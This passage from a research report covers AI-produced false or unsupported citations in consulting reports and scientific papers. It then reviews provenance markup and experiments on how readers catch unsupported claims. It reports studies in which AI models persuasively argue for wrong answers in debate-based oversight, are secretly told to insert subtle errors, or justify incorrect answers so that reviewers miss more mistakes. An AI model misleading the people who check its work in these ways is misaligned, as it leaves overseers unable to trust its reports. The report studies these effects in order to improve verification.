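KPMG, another large consulting firm, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report presents case studies of how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers, and cites 45 sources for them. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the report with an automated search and published its findings in June 2026.

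In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five citations accurately identify a real source. Another 28 probably refer to real web pages but have the wrong title, author or date, and the other 12 are too vague to trace. Most of these are not fabricated references, although GPTZero calls many of them "hallucinations".

GPTZero also compared 33 of the sources with the case studies that cited them. It published the two sets of verdicts separately, and combining them gives this table:

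| How accurately the citation identifies its source | Supports the case study | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertain (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "Hallucination" (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its case study, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero rated worst. These numbers are far too small to conclude that accurate citations are less reliable, but a reviewer who only looked up the titles would have learned very little about whether the sources supported the claims.

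KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway company used AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. In another case study, it said the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents to manage energy. The cited source is about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, Qurrent, and doesn't mention AI agents. Both sources are genuine and concern the right company, so they would look appropriate in a list of references.

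GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings and says it checked the claims selectively. But the Financial Times verified the errors, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG wrote about them. KPMG has since removed the report from its website, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*.

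The false claims about companies are established in this case, but AI use is only alleged. GPTZero infers it from the pattern of errors and its own detector, and suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

### Non-existent references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers, dating from 2020 to 2025, to estimate how common fabricated references are. They extracted each cited work's title and searched for it in an index built from two large databases of scientific literature, which matched 95.1 per cent of the references. They then used an AI model to remove items that were not academic works, repaired badly extracted titles and looked up the remaining references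 on Google Scholar.

Some genuine references always fail such a search, because of typing errors or because the databases don't list the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat every unmatched reference as invented. The share without a match was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they used that period as a baseline. In essence, if *u*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline share and *u*<sub>t</sub> is the share in month *t*, the estimated share of invented references is

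*h*<sub>t</sub> = *u*<sub>t</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>

| Collection | Type of paper | References examined | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

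Assuming the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Invented references are still rare enough for a casual check to miss. A peer reviewer who looked up 20 random references from PubMed Central papers would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding an invented one (1 − 0.9973²⁰).

Most of the affected papers had only a few false references among many genuine ones. The share of arXiv papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1. Identifiable researchers named in invented references had published 68.8 per cent more than the people named in comparable real references. A reviewer may therefore recognize the name, as with Crawford in the Deloitte report, and so not check the reference.

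Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the false references remained after peer review. Neither process is designed to audit reference lists, so these figures don't measure how well moderators and reviewers would detect false references if asked to check for them.

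The evidence that AI caused the rise is statistical. Invented references were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. So AI very likely caused most of the increase, but this evidence can't show whether AI produced any particular reference.

### Why known cases are mostly about fabricated references

A title search can expose a fabricated reference, and a program can run millions of these searches. But someone has to read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Fabricated references therefore make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

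Suppose that a set of reports contains *F* fabricated references and *W* wrong citations, and that the chances of anyone discovering each are *p*<sub>F</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub>. The expected ratio among known errors is

(*F* / *W*) × (*p*<sub>F</sub> / *p*<sub>W</sub>)

If reports contained ten fabricated references and 90 wrong citations, and people had a 50 per cent chance of discovering each fabricated reference but a 5 per cent chance of discovering each wrong citation, they would find about five fabricated references and 4.5 wrong citations. Fabricated references would then be more than half of the known errors but only a tenth of all errors. These discovery rates are invented, but there is little doubt that fabricated references are overrepresented among known errors. Onweller and colleagues also found in their audit that wrong citations were far more common than dead links.

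Courts' counts sometimes have the same bias. In a ruling quoted in Spill's *Court finds AI hallucinations in filing by former state senate candidate*, the judges deliberately left out real cases on the right topic whose holding the filing had "completely mischaracterized". They counted only cases that nobody could find by name, or that were not at the cited location and were irrelevant to the point. This is a sensible way to prove fabrication, but statistics compiled from such rulings would miss real cases that were misrepresented.

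Opposing lawyers have a reason to read the cited cases, and they find more errors. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a trademark dispute described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, they reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. Consulting reports have no opponent with a reason to check their sources. In the KPMG case, someone probably read the sources only because the titles were odd, since GPTZero's tool flags references whose titles or authors don't match. If the titles had been copied correctly, the same case studies might still be online.

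The known cases also leave out every error that a reviewer caught before publication, so they can't show how often review fails.

### Misattribution or a failure to check

Most of these errors passed review because nobody opened the source. The lawyers in *Lacey* admitted this, and Malatsi thought lack of verification was the most likely explanation in South Africa. Deloitte's staff did check the AI output, but there is no record of what they believed about the errors they missed.

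Wilner comes closest to describing misattribution. Until he opened *National Steel Products*, he had reason to credit the quotation to a real court that never wrote it. But the brief explicitly but wrongly cited that decision as the source, so he did not have to infer one for an uncited sentence from the notes around it.

KPMG's report has both features that could lead a reader to make that inference. GPTZero noticed that one note appeared to be two paragraphs late, so a genuine article seemed to support the wrong text. The report also described a chatbot that let Emirates airline passengers change their flights. In fact, the "chatbot" is a robot assistant that can't change bookings. The false claim was outside the part of the report with notes. Like the ridership figure, it was an unsupported claim in a document with many real sources. No one has asked the report's readers where they thought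 the claim came from.

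## Ways to mark which source supports which words

The late note in KPMG's report could mislead readers because an ordinary note doesn't show which words it covers or which part of the source supports them. Provenance markup records both, using machine-readable labels that link a stretch of text to the exact source passage it is based on and describe how the two are related. Existing designs range from one citation per paragraph to labels on single phrases.

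### From paragraphs to phrases

The least precise way to mark sources is to put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. Wikipedia's *Why most sentences should be cited* advises editors to put each citation beside the material it verifies, because someone may later rearrange the paragraph and readers may mistake its uncited sentences for unsourced ones. Other readers may assume the citation covers the whole paragraph and miss a sentence that the source doesn't support.

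Citing every sentence solves most of this, but a sentence can contain more than one claim. If the Port Ellery report had said "Trip times fell by 12 per cent and ridership rose by a third", a note at the end would seem to support both claims, even though the source supports only the first. Sarkar and colleagues describe an interface, Traceable Texts, that links phrases in an AI-written summary to the corresponding phrases in its source. In this interface, the words about ridership would have no link.

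### Pointers to characters in the source

A citation links a place in the report to a place in the source. The positions that OpenAI stores with each citation mark the place in the report. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of the company's programming interface (API) that marks both places.

A developer sends documents with a question, and the system splits the documents into sentences. The Claude model writes its answer in blocks and can point from each block to one or more source sentences. Software converts each pointer into a location and adds the text found there. In the documentation's example, the source reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer's words "the grass is green" point to characters 0 to 20, counting from zero, with 20 being the first character after the passage. The answer's opening words, "According to the document", have no pointer. For PDFs, the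 location is only a range of pages, but the data still include the passage.

Because software supplies the passage, Claude shouldn't be able to misquote it. But the documentation doesn't describe any step that tests whether the passage supports the claim, and the API doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. Anthropic tells developers who extract facts from documents to check that each fact has a citation. Its launch announcement includes a testimonial from the financial software company Endex that the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%", but doesn't explain how Endex measured the change.

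A precise pointer can still leave out context the reader needs. The software developer Simon Willison published the output from a test on one of his own articles. Claude wrote that 18 organizations had broken "the GPT-4 barrier" and cited characters 288 to 531 of the article. That passage mentions the 18 organizations but begins by saying that "this has changed completely", and a reader has to find the preceding text to learn what "this" was.

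### Searching the source for a quotation

In many systems, the model types out a quotation and a program then searches the source for it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this check in an early experiment on supervising AI systems. AI "experts" that could read a science-fiction story argued about a question on it in front of judges who could not. A program labelled each quotation the experts gave as verified if it matched the text and unverified if it did not. The judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

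Models differ widely in how often their quotations match the source. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of long answers to veterinary questions, 93 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched their source exactly, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 42 per cent for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 often shortened quotations with an ellipsis, and allowing for this raised its rate to 95 per cent. An AI classifier found that most of the remaining mismatches differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases.

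A strict search therefore produces many false alarms. For example, lawyers put a changed capital in square brackets, as in "[W]here". The instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of tools for finding false legal citations, exclude such words from the search. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, the AI model that wrote the material often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied, which is a legitimate way to quote a statute. The checking program therefore accepts separate fragments if each appears word for word in the act.

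A program that checks quotations can accept joined fragments from a statute, because the opening words are meant to be read with each subparagraph. In ordinary prose, a program that does this will also accept a quotation that leaves out a "not" or an important condition between the fragments.

### Quotations that support only part of a claim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well exact quotations support the claims they are attached to. They asked 14 models 222 medical questions, gave them relevant sections of four American clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing for small formatting differences and ellipses. An AI judge then decided whether each claim's quotations supported all of it. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases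 without seeing the judge's verdicts, which closely matched both sets of labels (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81).

The table shows six of the models, with each figure as a share of all the model's claims.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
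| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. The other claims usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, the model wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation supported the advice and the dose but didn't mention the twelfth week. Less often, a claim overstated the strength of a recommendation or extended it to more patients than the guideline covered.

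For the last column, an AI judge searched the sections that the model had read for evidence of the missing details. It found that the guideline fully supported another 48 per cent of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the model had quoted too little of the guideline to show this. A reader who relied on the quotation alone could not have confirmed these claims and might have rejected them.

Part of the difference between models comes from sentence length, because long sentences are harder to support in full and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them. But Claude Opus 5 also scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that quotations must support every point helped most of them, but didn't close the gap.

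### Labels for how a passage supports a claim

A source may state a claim outright, contain it in a longer form or only imply it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to label these differences as it writes. After each sentence of its answer, the model adds one or more triples of the form

(document, source sentence, relation)

A triple such as (d1, s6, Quotation) points to sentence 6 of document 1. The relation takes one of three values:

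- *Quotation*: the answer copies some or all of the source's wording, with only minor grammatical changes.
- *Compression*: the answer condenses longer material and keeps the key information.
- *Inference*: the answer states a conclusion that follows from the source, perhaps by combining sentences or using common sense.

"Quotation" is looser here than in ordinary use, so a program can't confirm the label by searching for an exact match.

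Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on answers whose labels GPT-4o had proposed and experts had checked. They then rewarded it for matching both the text and the triples of reference answers. The trained model had an F1 score of 92.4 for finding the right documents, but only 51.2 when the source sentence and the relation also had to match the reference. All 14 other models scored lower on this stricter test, with GLM-4.5 the closest at 44.6, but they were given only written instructions and an example.

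An AI judge and three human experts also rated the labels from 0 to 5. Each cell shows the AI judge's average, then the human average.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 / 4.16 | 2.45 / 2.57 | 1.40 / 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 / 3.95 | 1.09 / 1.28 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.13 / 3.59 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 / 3.22 | 1.97 / 2.33 | 0.29 / 0.63 |

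Labels were therefore least reliable for inferences, where readers most need help. The scoring rule probably exaggerates the drop. A model scored zero for any relation that appeared in the reference answer but not in its own, so citing the right sentence but calling an inference a quotation scored the same as finding no evidence. That mistake still matters, because a "quotation" label suggests that readers have little left to check. Newer models may do better.

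Sarkar and colleagues propose labels that would draw finer distinctions. Suppose a source says that the cat sat on the mat. A reader can infer from that sentence alone that the cat is able to sit. To infer that an animal sat on the mat, the reader must also accept that a cat is an animal. Wei and colleagues would label both claims as inferences, while Sarkar and colleagues would label the second as depending on an assumption.

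This distinction could help with the ridership sentence. An agent might infer from the shorter trip times that more people took the bus. A label could show that this inference assumes faster buses attract passengers, and the reader could then see that the argument gives no basis for the figure of a third.

Sarkar and colleagues recognize that such labels could multiply, because almost any inference depends on some unstated premise. They suggest starting with a long list from linguistics and the theory of argument, then keeping only the relations that annotators can tell apart and readers find useful. They leave open how to divide a complex sentence into claims, and what to show when two passages conflict.

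### Exact passages from a tool's output

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three relations to agents that answer questions about images using tools such as a text reader, a calculator and a web search. Each sentence of the answer comes with a record of the tool call it relies on, the passage from that tool's output and which of the three relations applies. If the text reader returns "Yamaha" for a photograph of a motorcycle, the agent can cite that output for the maker's name and a web search for the year the company began racing.

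An AI model wrote the records used for training, under the rule that each passage must be an exact substring of the tool's output, matching it character by character. During training, each record *j* for sentence *i* had to pass three checks: the tool call exists (*v*<sup>turn</sup>), the passage comes from its output (*v*<sup>src</sup>), and the passage supports the sentence in the way the label says (*v*<sup>rel</sup>). Each check scores 1 or 0, and multiplying them gives

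*v*<sub>ij</sub> = *v*<sub>ij</sub><sup>turn</sup> × *v*<sub>ij</sub><sup>src</sup> × *v*<sub>ij</sub><sup>rel</sup>

The system then multiplies the scores of all the records in the answer, so one bad record reduces the whole reward to zero. A correct and fully traceable answer earns up to 50 per cent more if the agent cites most of the tool calls it made.

After this training, 93.6 per cent of answers passed all three checks, up from 77.5 per cent before the reward stage. These were short answers, with an average of about 2.6 records each in the data set. If records fail independently and at the same rate, the chance that all 40 records in a longer report would pass is

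0.936<sup>40/2.57</sup> ≈ 0.36

Even a high pass rate on short answers would therefore leave most long reports with at least one bad record.

A simple program could make the first two checks, but Yu and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for all three when they evaluated the answers. The 93.6 per cent figure therefore depends on Gemini's judgements even for facts that a text search could have settled.

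### The bus-lane paragraph with its markup

The table marks up the paragraph about Port Ellery. The passages are invented, like the rest of the example. The agent fills in the first four columns, and the last column shows the result of checking them.

| Sentence in the report | Document and sentence number | Passage | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bus trip times in Port Ellery fell by 12 per cent during the trial. | City evaluation, 14 | "Average bus trip times fell by 12 per cent during the trial." | Quotation | Supported |
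| Ridership rose by a third. | None | None | None | No source |
| Local shops lost no trade. | Shopkeepers' survey, 9 | "Half the shopkeepers reported no change in trade, and a third reported a fall." | Compression | Passage weaker than the claim |
| A follow-up study confirmed the effect. | Follow-up study, 3 | "The follow-up confirmed the earlier findings." | Compression | No such document retrieved |

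Because the ridership sentence's record is empty, the officer no longer has to guess whether note 1 or note 2 covers it. The sentence also no longer appears connected to the city's evaluation.

The agent's label for the shops sentence is wrong, and none of Wei and colleagues' other labels would be right, because all three assume that the source supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues' term "scope inflation" fits better, since the sentence extends a finding about half the shopkeepers to all of them. A practical set of labels would need a way to record that a passage supports only a weaker claim.

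The markup would also need a label for "no source". Wei and colleagues require a triple for every factual sentence, and Yu and colleagues' format check rejects any answer containing a sentence without a record. An agent trained under either rule could respond by leaving out the ridership figure, which would be a good result. It could also cite the city's evaluation for the figure and quote the sentence about trip times. The document would exist and the quotation would match, so the markup would turn an uncited claim into a wrong citation that looks well checked.

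### What a program can check

A program can confirm that the agent retrieved a document and that the quoted passage appears in it. For the follow-up study, the program would compare the title with the agent's list of retrieved pages, find no match and stop. *Who Checks the Citations?* uses a similar order for legal citations, checking first that the case exists, then that the quotations from it match, and finally that it decided what the writer says it did. If the case doesn't exist, the other checks are unnecessary. The follow-up study might still exist, but the agent didn't retrieve a copy to quote from.

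A program can also list every sentence without a record, but deciding which of them need one takes judgement. For example, "Ridership rose by a third" needs a source, but "This report covers three topics" does not. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to decide, and it classed only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences as claims. This was partly because Haiku often put its evidence inside quotations, which the software removed, leaving little text to classify.

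Deciding whether a passage supports a claim also takes judgement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tells an AI checker to accept a legal citation only if the cited page supports the specific claim, not merely because the case is on the right topic. An overseer can give this task to an automated checker, but the verdict will be less certain than the result of a text search. An interface that showed one green tick for both would hide that difference.

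Wikipedia has a different warning tag for each of the two problems. Editors add "citation needed" to a statement without a source, as they might for the ridership sentence. They add "failed verification" only after opening a cited source and finding that it has useful information on the topic but doesn't support the text, as with the shopkeepers' survey. One version of this tag marks the exact words that the source doesn't support. Volunteers add the tags by hand, so an untagged sentence may be one nobody has checked.

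### True quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out the words around it. For example, the agent could quote only "no change in trade" from the shopkeepers' survey, which would seem to confirm that shops lost no trade. Anthropic's system would make this harder because the smallest unit it cites from an ordinary text document is a sentence, so the reader would also see that a third of shopkeepers reported a fall. It would not help if the survey had reported the fall in the next sentence.

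The experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that verified quotations may help little when only one side selects the evidence. In one arrangement, a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In the other, two experts argued for opposite answers. The experts in both arrangements could present verified quotations.

| Judges | No expert | One expert | Two opposing experts |
|---|---|---|---|
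| AI models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

AI judges did little better than chance with one expert, and they became less accurate as the expert became more persuasive. They did better with opposing experts, but those experts also rebutted each other, so we can't credit the improvement to the extra quotations alone. Still, the improvement suggests that markup should point to contrary passages as well as supporting ones. Sarkar and colleagues describe an interface called attribution gradients that classifies each piece of evidence as supporting or contradicting a claim.

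### Links added after the text

Software can also add links to a finished text by finding the source passage most similar to each sentence. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, tested this in 2023 on summaries for intelligence and emergency analysts. For each summary sentence, a program proposed up to three source sentences with similar meanings, and people judged whether these supported it. When GPT-3.5 only reworded sentences that another program had selected from the source, people found full support for at least 74 per cent of summary sentences about news and cyber threats, and 58.9 per cent of those about disasters. The links were worse when GPT-3.5 wrote the summary freely. For news, this may be partly because the program then had more source sentences to choose from.

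Cybersecurity experts rated the links as giving full support more often than analysts without that background did. The experts may have filled in missing steps from their own knowledge. If so, a link that satisfies a specialist could still leave a council officer unable to follow the reasoning.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) also aligns each citation with the closest source passage after the model has written it, and reports that this substantially improves on its baseline. But unless the program rejects weak matches, it will return the closest passage even when nothing in the source supports the claim. For the ridership sentence, that could easily be the evaluation's sentence about trip times.

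A good match also doesn't show what the model used when it wrote the sentence, a weakness that the faithfulness tests exposed. Records written along with the answer have the same limitation. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce it in their training data by deleting each cited passage and checking whether the answer or its records changed. If nothing changed, they discarded the example. This and their other filters left 14,183 of 23,655 examples. The deletion test can discard examples with good evidence, since a claim supported by two independent sources would stay the same if either one were deleted. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do "not prove that the model internally used the evidence causally".

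## Experiments on which formats help readers find unsupported claims

Provenance markup can record that the ridership sentence has no source, but this helps the council officer only if they notice the empty record and act on it. Several teams have tested how people respond to links, passages, warnings and other aids. Evaluating a format requires measuring how often readers accept right claims as well as how often they reject wrong ones, because a format that made readers reject everything would catch every error but also lead them to reject every correct claim.

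### Full sources, selected passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of showing the evidence behind an AI system's answers. They gave 162 American adults short answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the whole article, and a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer's wording. The third saw an explanation from an AI model, which the instructions described as a different AI checking the answer.

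| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the groups made very different mistakes. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong ones. If exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong in every group, the share accepted is *A* = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w* and the share judged correctly is *C* = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*). Subtracting one from the other gives

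*w* = (*A* − *C* + 0.3) / 0.6

People therefore accepted about 26 per cent of the wrong answers and 91 per cent of the right ones when they had the whole article, 19 and 84 per cent when they had passages, and 60 and 98 per cent when they had an AI explanation. The AI explanation more than doubled the share of errors people missed, but they felt just as confident.

However, the explanations were not a fair test of automated checking. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The result shows that a one-sided explanation can do harm when it looks like an independent check. A model told to look for faults might help readers more.

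Passages saved time and helped people catch the most errors, but also led them to reject more correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence. The whole article was most useful for answers that summarized several points, such as a study's main finding. People with the article judged these answers significantly more accurately than people with an explanation, and also more accurately than people with passages, though that second difference could be chance. "Local shops lost no trade" is a summary of this kind, so an officer with three passages from the survey might not have enough to judge it.

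Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the evidence, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. Their figures therefore apply to readers who have already decided to check, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a source.

### Links between phrases

In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), readers could hover over a phrase in an AI-written summary of a medical note and see the matching passage highlighted in the note. An invented phrase would either have no link or lead to a related passage that might contradict it. For example, one summary mentioned extra tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked line described her high blood pressure as stable.

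Twenty people completed the study, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council. Each answered four questions about summaries that contained real errors by GPT-4, two with the links and two without. They answered 70 per cent correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5 per cent without (five of 40). They took 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without. Their confidence did not differ significantly, so people without links had little sense of how often they were wrong. With error-free summaries, they answered 90 per cent correctly with links and 75 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

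This is a very large improvement, but the questions directed people to the facts that the summary had got wrong, whereas a reviewer has to decide where to look. The errors included both contradictions of the note and additions it didn't support, and the published results combine the two. The results therefore don't show whether a missing link alone makes readers suspicious, which is how they would have to catch the ridership sentence.

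*HoT* (2025) tested similar highlighting, with a much less encouraging result. AI models solved arithmetic and reading problems, highlighting the key facts in each question and the places where their answers used them. Sixty-three students then had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them.

| Measure | With highlights | Without |
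|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights raised accuracy on right answers by 5.7 percentage points and lowered it on wrong ones by 17.4. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, highlights improve overall accuracy only when

5.7*p* > 17.4(1 − *p*)

The paper argues that highlights should still help in practice, since AI answers are usually right. Highlights do raise overall accuracy when more than about 75 per cent of the answers are right. If 90 per cent were right, overall accuracy would rise by about three points, but students would miss 45 per cent of the errors with highlights, compared with 28 per cent without them. Highlights would therefore be a poor choice for a reviewer whose job is to find errors.

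The two experiments probably had different results because the errors were in different places. In the medical summaries, a link could put a wrong phrase next to the text that contradicted it. In an arithmetic problem, the model could copy every highlighted fact correctly and then miscalculate, so the highlights would draw attention to the part that was right. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it suggests that phrase links will be better at exposing altered facts than faulty conclusions. For example, a correct link on "12 per cent" would not show an officer whether faster buses had attracted more passengers.

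Links can also be wrong. Clinicians checked 159 of the links in the medical summaries and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 had slight differences in meaning and 12 were incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers overestimate how well the source supports a claim.

### Marking claims as wrong

Some interfaces show evidence and also mark the claims that have failed a check. In the second experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 90 people whose jobs included data analysis rated ten statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw citations that listed the steps of the analysis in plain language.

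| Statements | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Incorrect | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones when they had no explanation, but separated the two almost perfectly when they had citations. However, the interface had coloured each wrong claim red and highlighted the conflicting figure in the analysis, so people could identify the wrong claims just by trusting the colour. One wrong statement, for instance, said the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844.

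Participants who saw the code had to find the mistakes themselves, so their results better indicate how people check claims without help. Their average rating of 0.03 for wrong statements suggests that they were still unsure after seeing the evidence. One wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

The researchers also chose which claims to mark, so the red marks were always right, and they showed the analysis without readers having to open it. In an earlier experiment with another 90 people, none of the statements were wrong, and citations and code raised the average rating by similar amounts, from 0.93 without an explanation to 2.55 and 2.44 respectively. The experiments show that people believe accurate warnings and find correct claims more convincing when they can see the analysis. They don't show what happens when an automated checker misses an error and marks it in the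 same blue as a correct claim.

### Marking claims that have no source

A program can flag a claim as having no source without knowing whether it is true. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested a version of this idea in InkSync, a text editor in which an AI model suggests changes to a draft. If a suggestion adds information that wasn't in the draft, the editor warns that it is new and unverified, and offers search queries for checking it. An audit view later highlights any of these additions still in the text. The model only has to recognize new information, and its labels matched a human annotator's for 97.5 per cent of 200 suggestions.

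Thirty-five participants used the editor to personalize short emails for a travel agency. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to include subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept 23.4 per cent of the wrong suggestions out of their emails without warnings, and 43.5 per cent with warnings and search queries. When a separate audit followed, the two stages together stopped 73 per cent.

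If the audited emails were typical, the audit found about half of the errors that remained after editing. But more than half of the wrong suggestions got through despite the warning. The warning evidently made some people check, but not every time. Participants started about two checks per email, although the model made about six suggestions, and each check took 44 seconds on average.

The editor always showed the warnings and search queries together, so either could have caused the improvement. Participants also seem to have done the task without warnings first, so some of the gain may come from practice or growing suspicion. The comparison covers only wrong suggestions, so if participants became more cautious about everything, they may also have rejected accurate suggestions more often.

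In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that marks unsupported claims in an AI model's answers. It splits each answer and the underlying scientific papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims from the papers the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers questioned the model about a set of papers and edited text it had written, using this interface for one task and ordinary source citations for the other.

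The participating researchers trusted the model significantly less after using the new interface, but they didn't edit its text significantly more or feel less confident in the result. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the AI text to avoid a tiring task. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown, but found the screen cluttered and harder to use in the time they had.

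The measure of editing, Levenshtein distance, may have missed some useful corrections. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. Deleting "by a third" from the ridership sentence would barely affect the score, while rewording a correct paragraph could change it a great deal. Still, there is no sign in the results that the marks led to more correction.

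PaperTrail required more work from its users than InkSync did. InkSync warned people about one suggestion at a time, when they had to accept or dismiss it. The researchers using PaperTrail had to notice a mark, decide what it meant for the text and then rewrite a passage. This may be why InkSync's warnings changed what people did while PaperTrail's marks changed only how they felt, although the tasks and participants were also very different. For the council report, a tool might therefore make the officer choose whether to keep, check or delete the ridership sentence instead of just colouring it.

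A plain statement that no evidence exists may also help. A review by Blanchard and colleagues includes such statements among the cues that have changed people's behaviour. The relevant study, by Kaate and others, used an AI-generated "persona", a fictional customer for product research, that invented answers when its data contained none. A statement that no evidence exists is similar to a "no source" label, but the persona was answering questions in conversation, not adding an unsupported sentence to a cited paragraph.

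### Disclaimers and uncertainty highlighting

General warnings are easier to add because nobody has to identify the doubtful claims. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three simple changes to an AI model's advice in an experiment with 400 people:

- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the information.
- Uncertainty highlighting coloured words red or pink when the model had given them a low probability.
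- An implicit answer argued for a choice without naming it, so people had to work out what the advice was.

A fourth group saw the advice unchanged. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave an answer, saw advice that might be right or wrong, and answered again. The table shows how often they adopted the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

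| Format | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three formats reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least part of the experiment, but with highlighting and implicit answers, people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measured how well people told the two apart by dividing how often they followed right advice (first column) by how often they followed wrong advice (second column). A ratio of 1 would mean they followed both equally often. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, from 1.17 with unchanged advice to 1.62.

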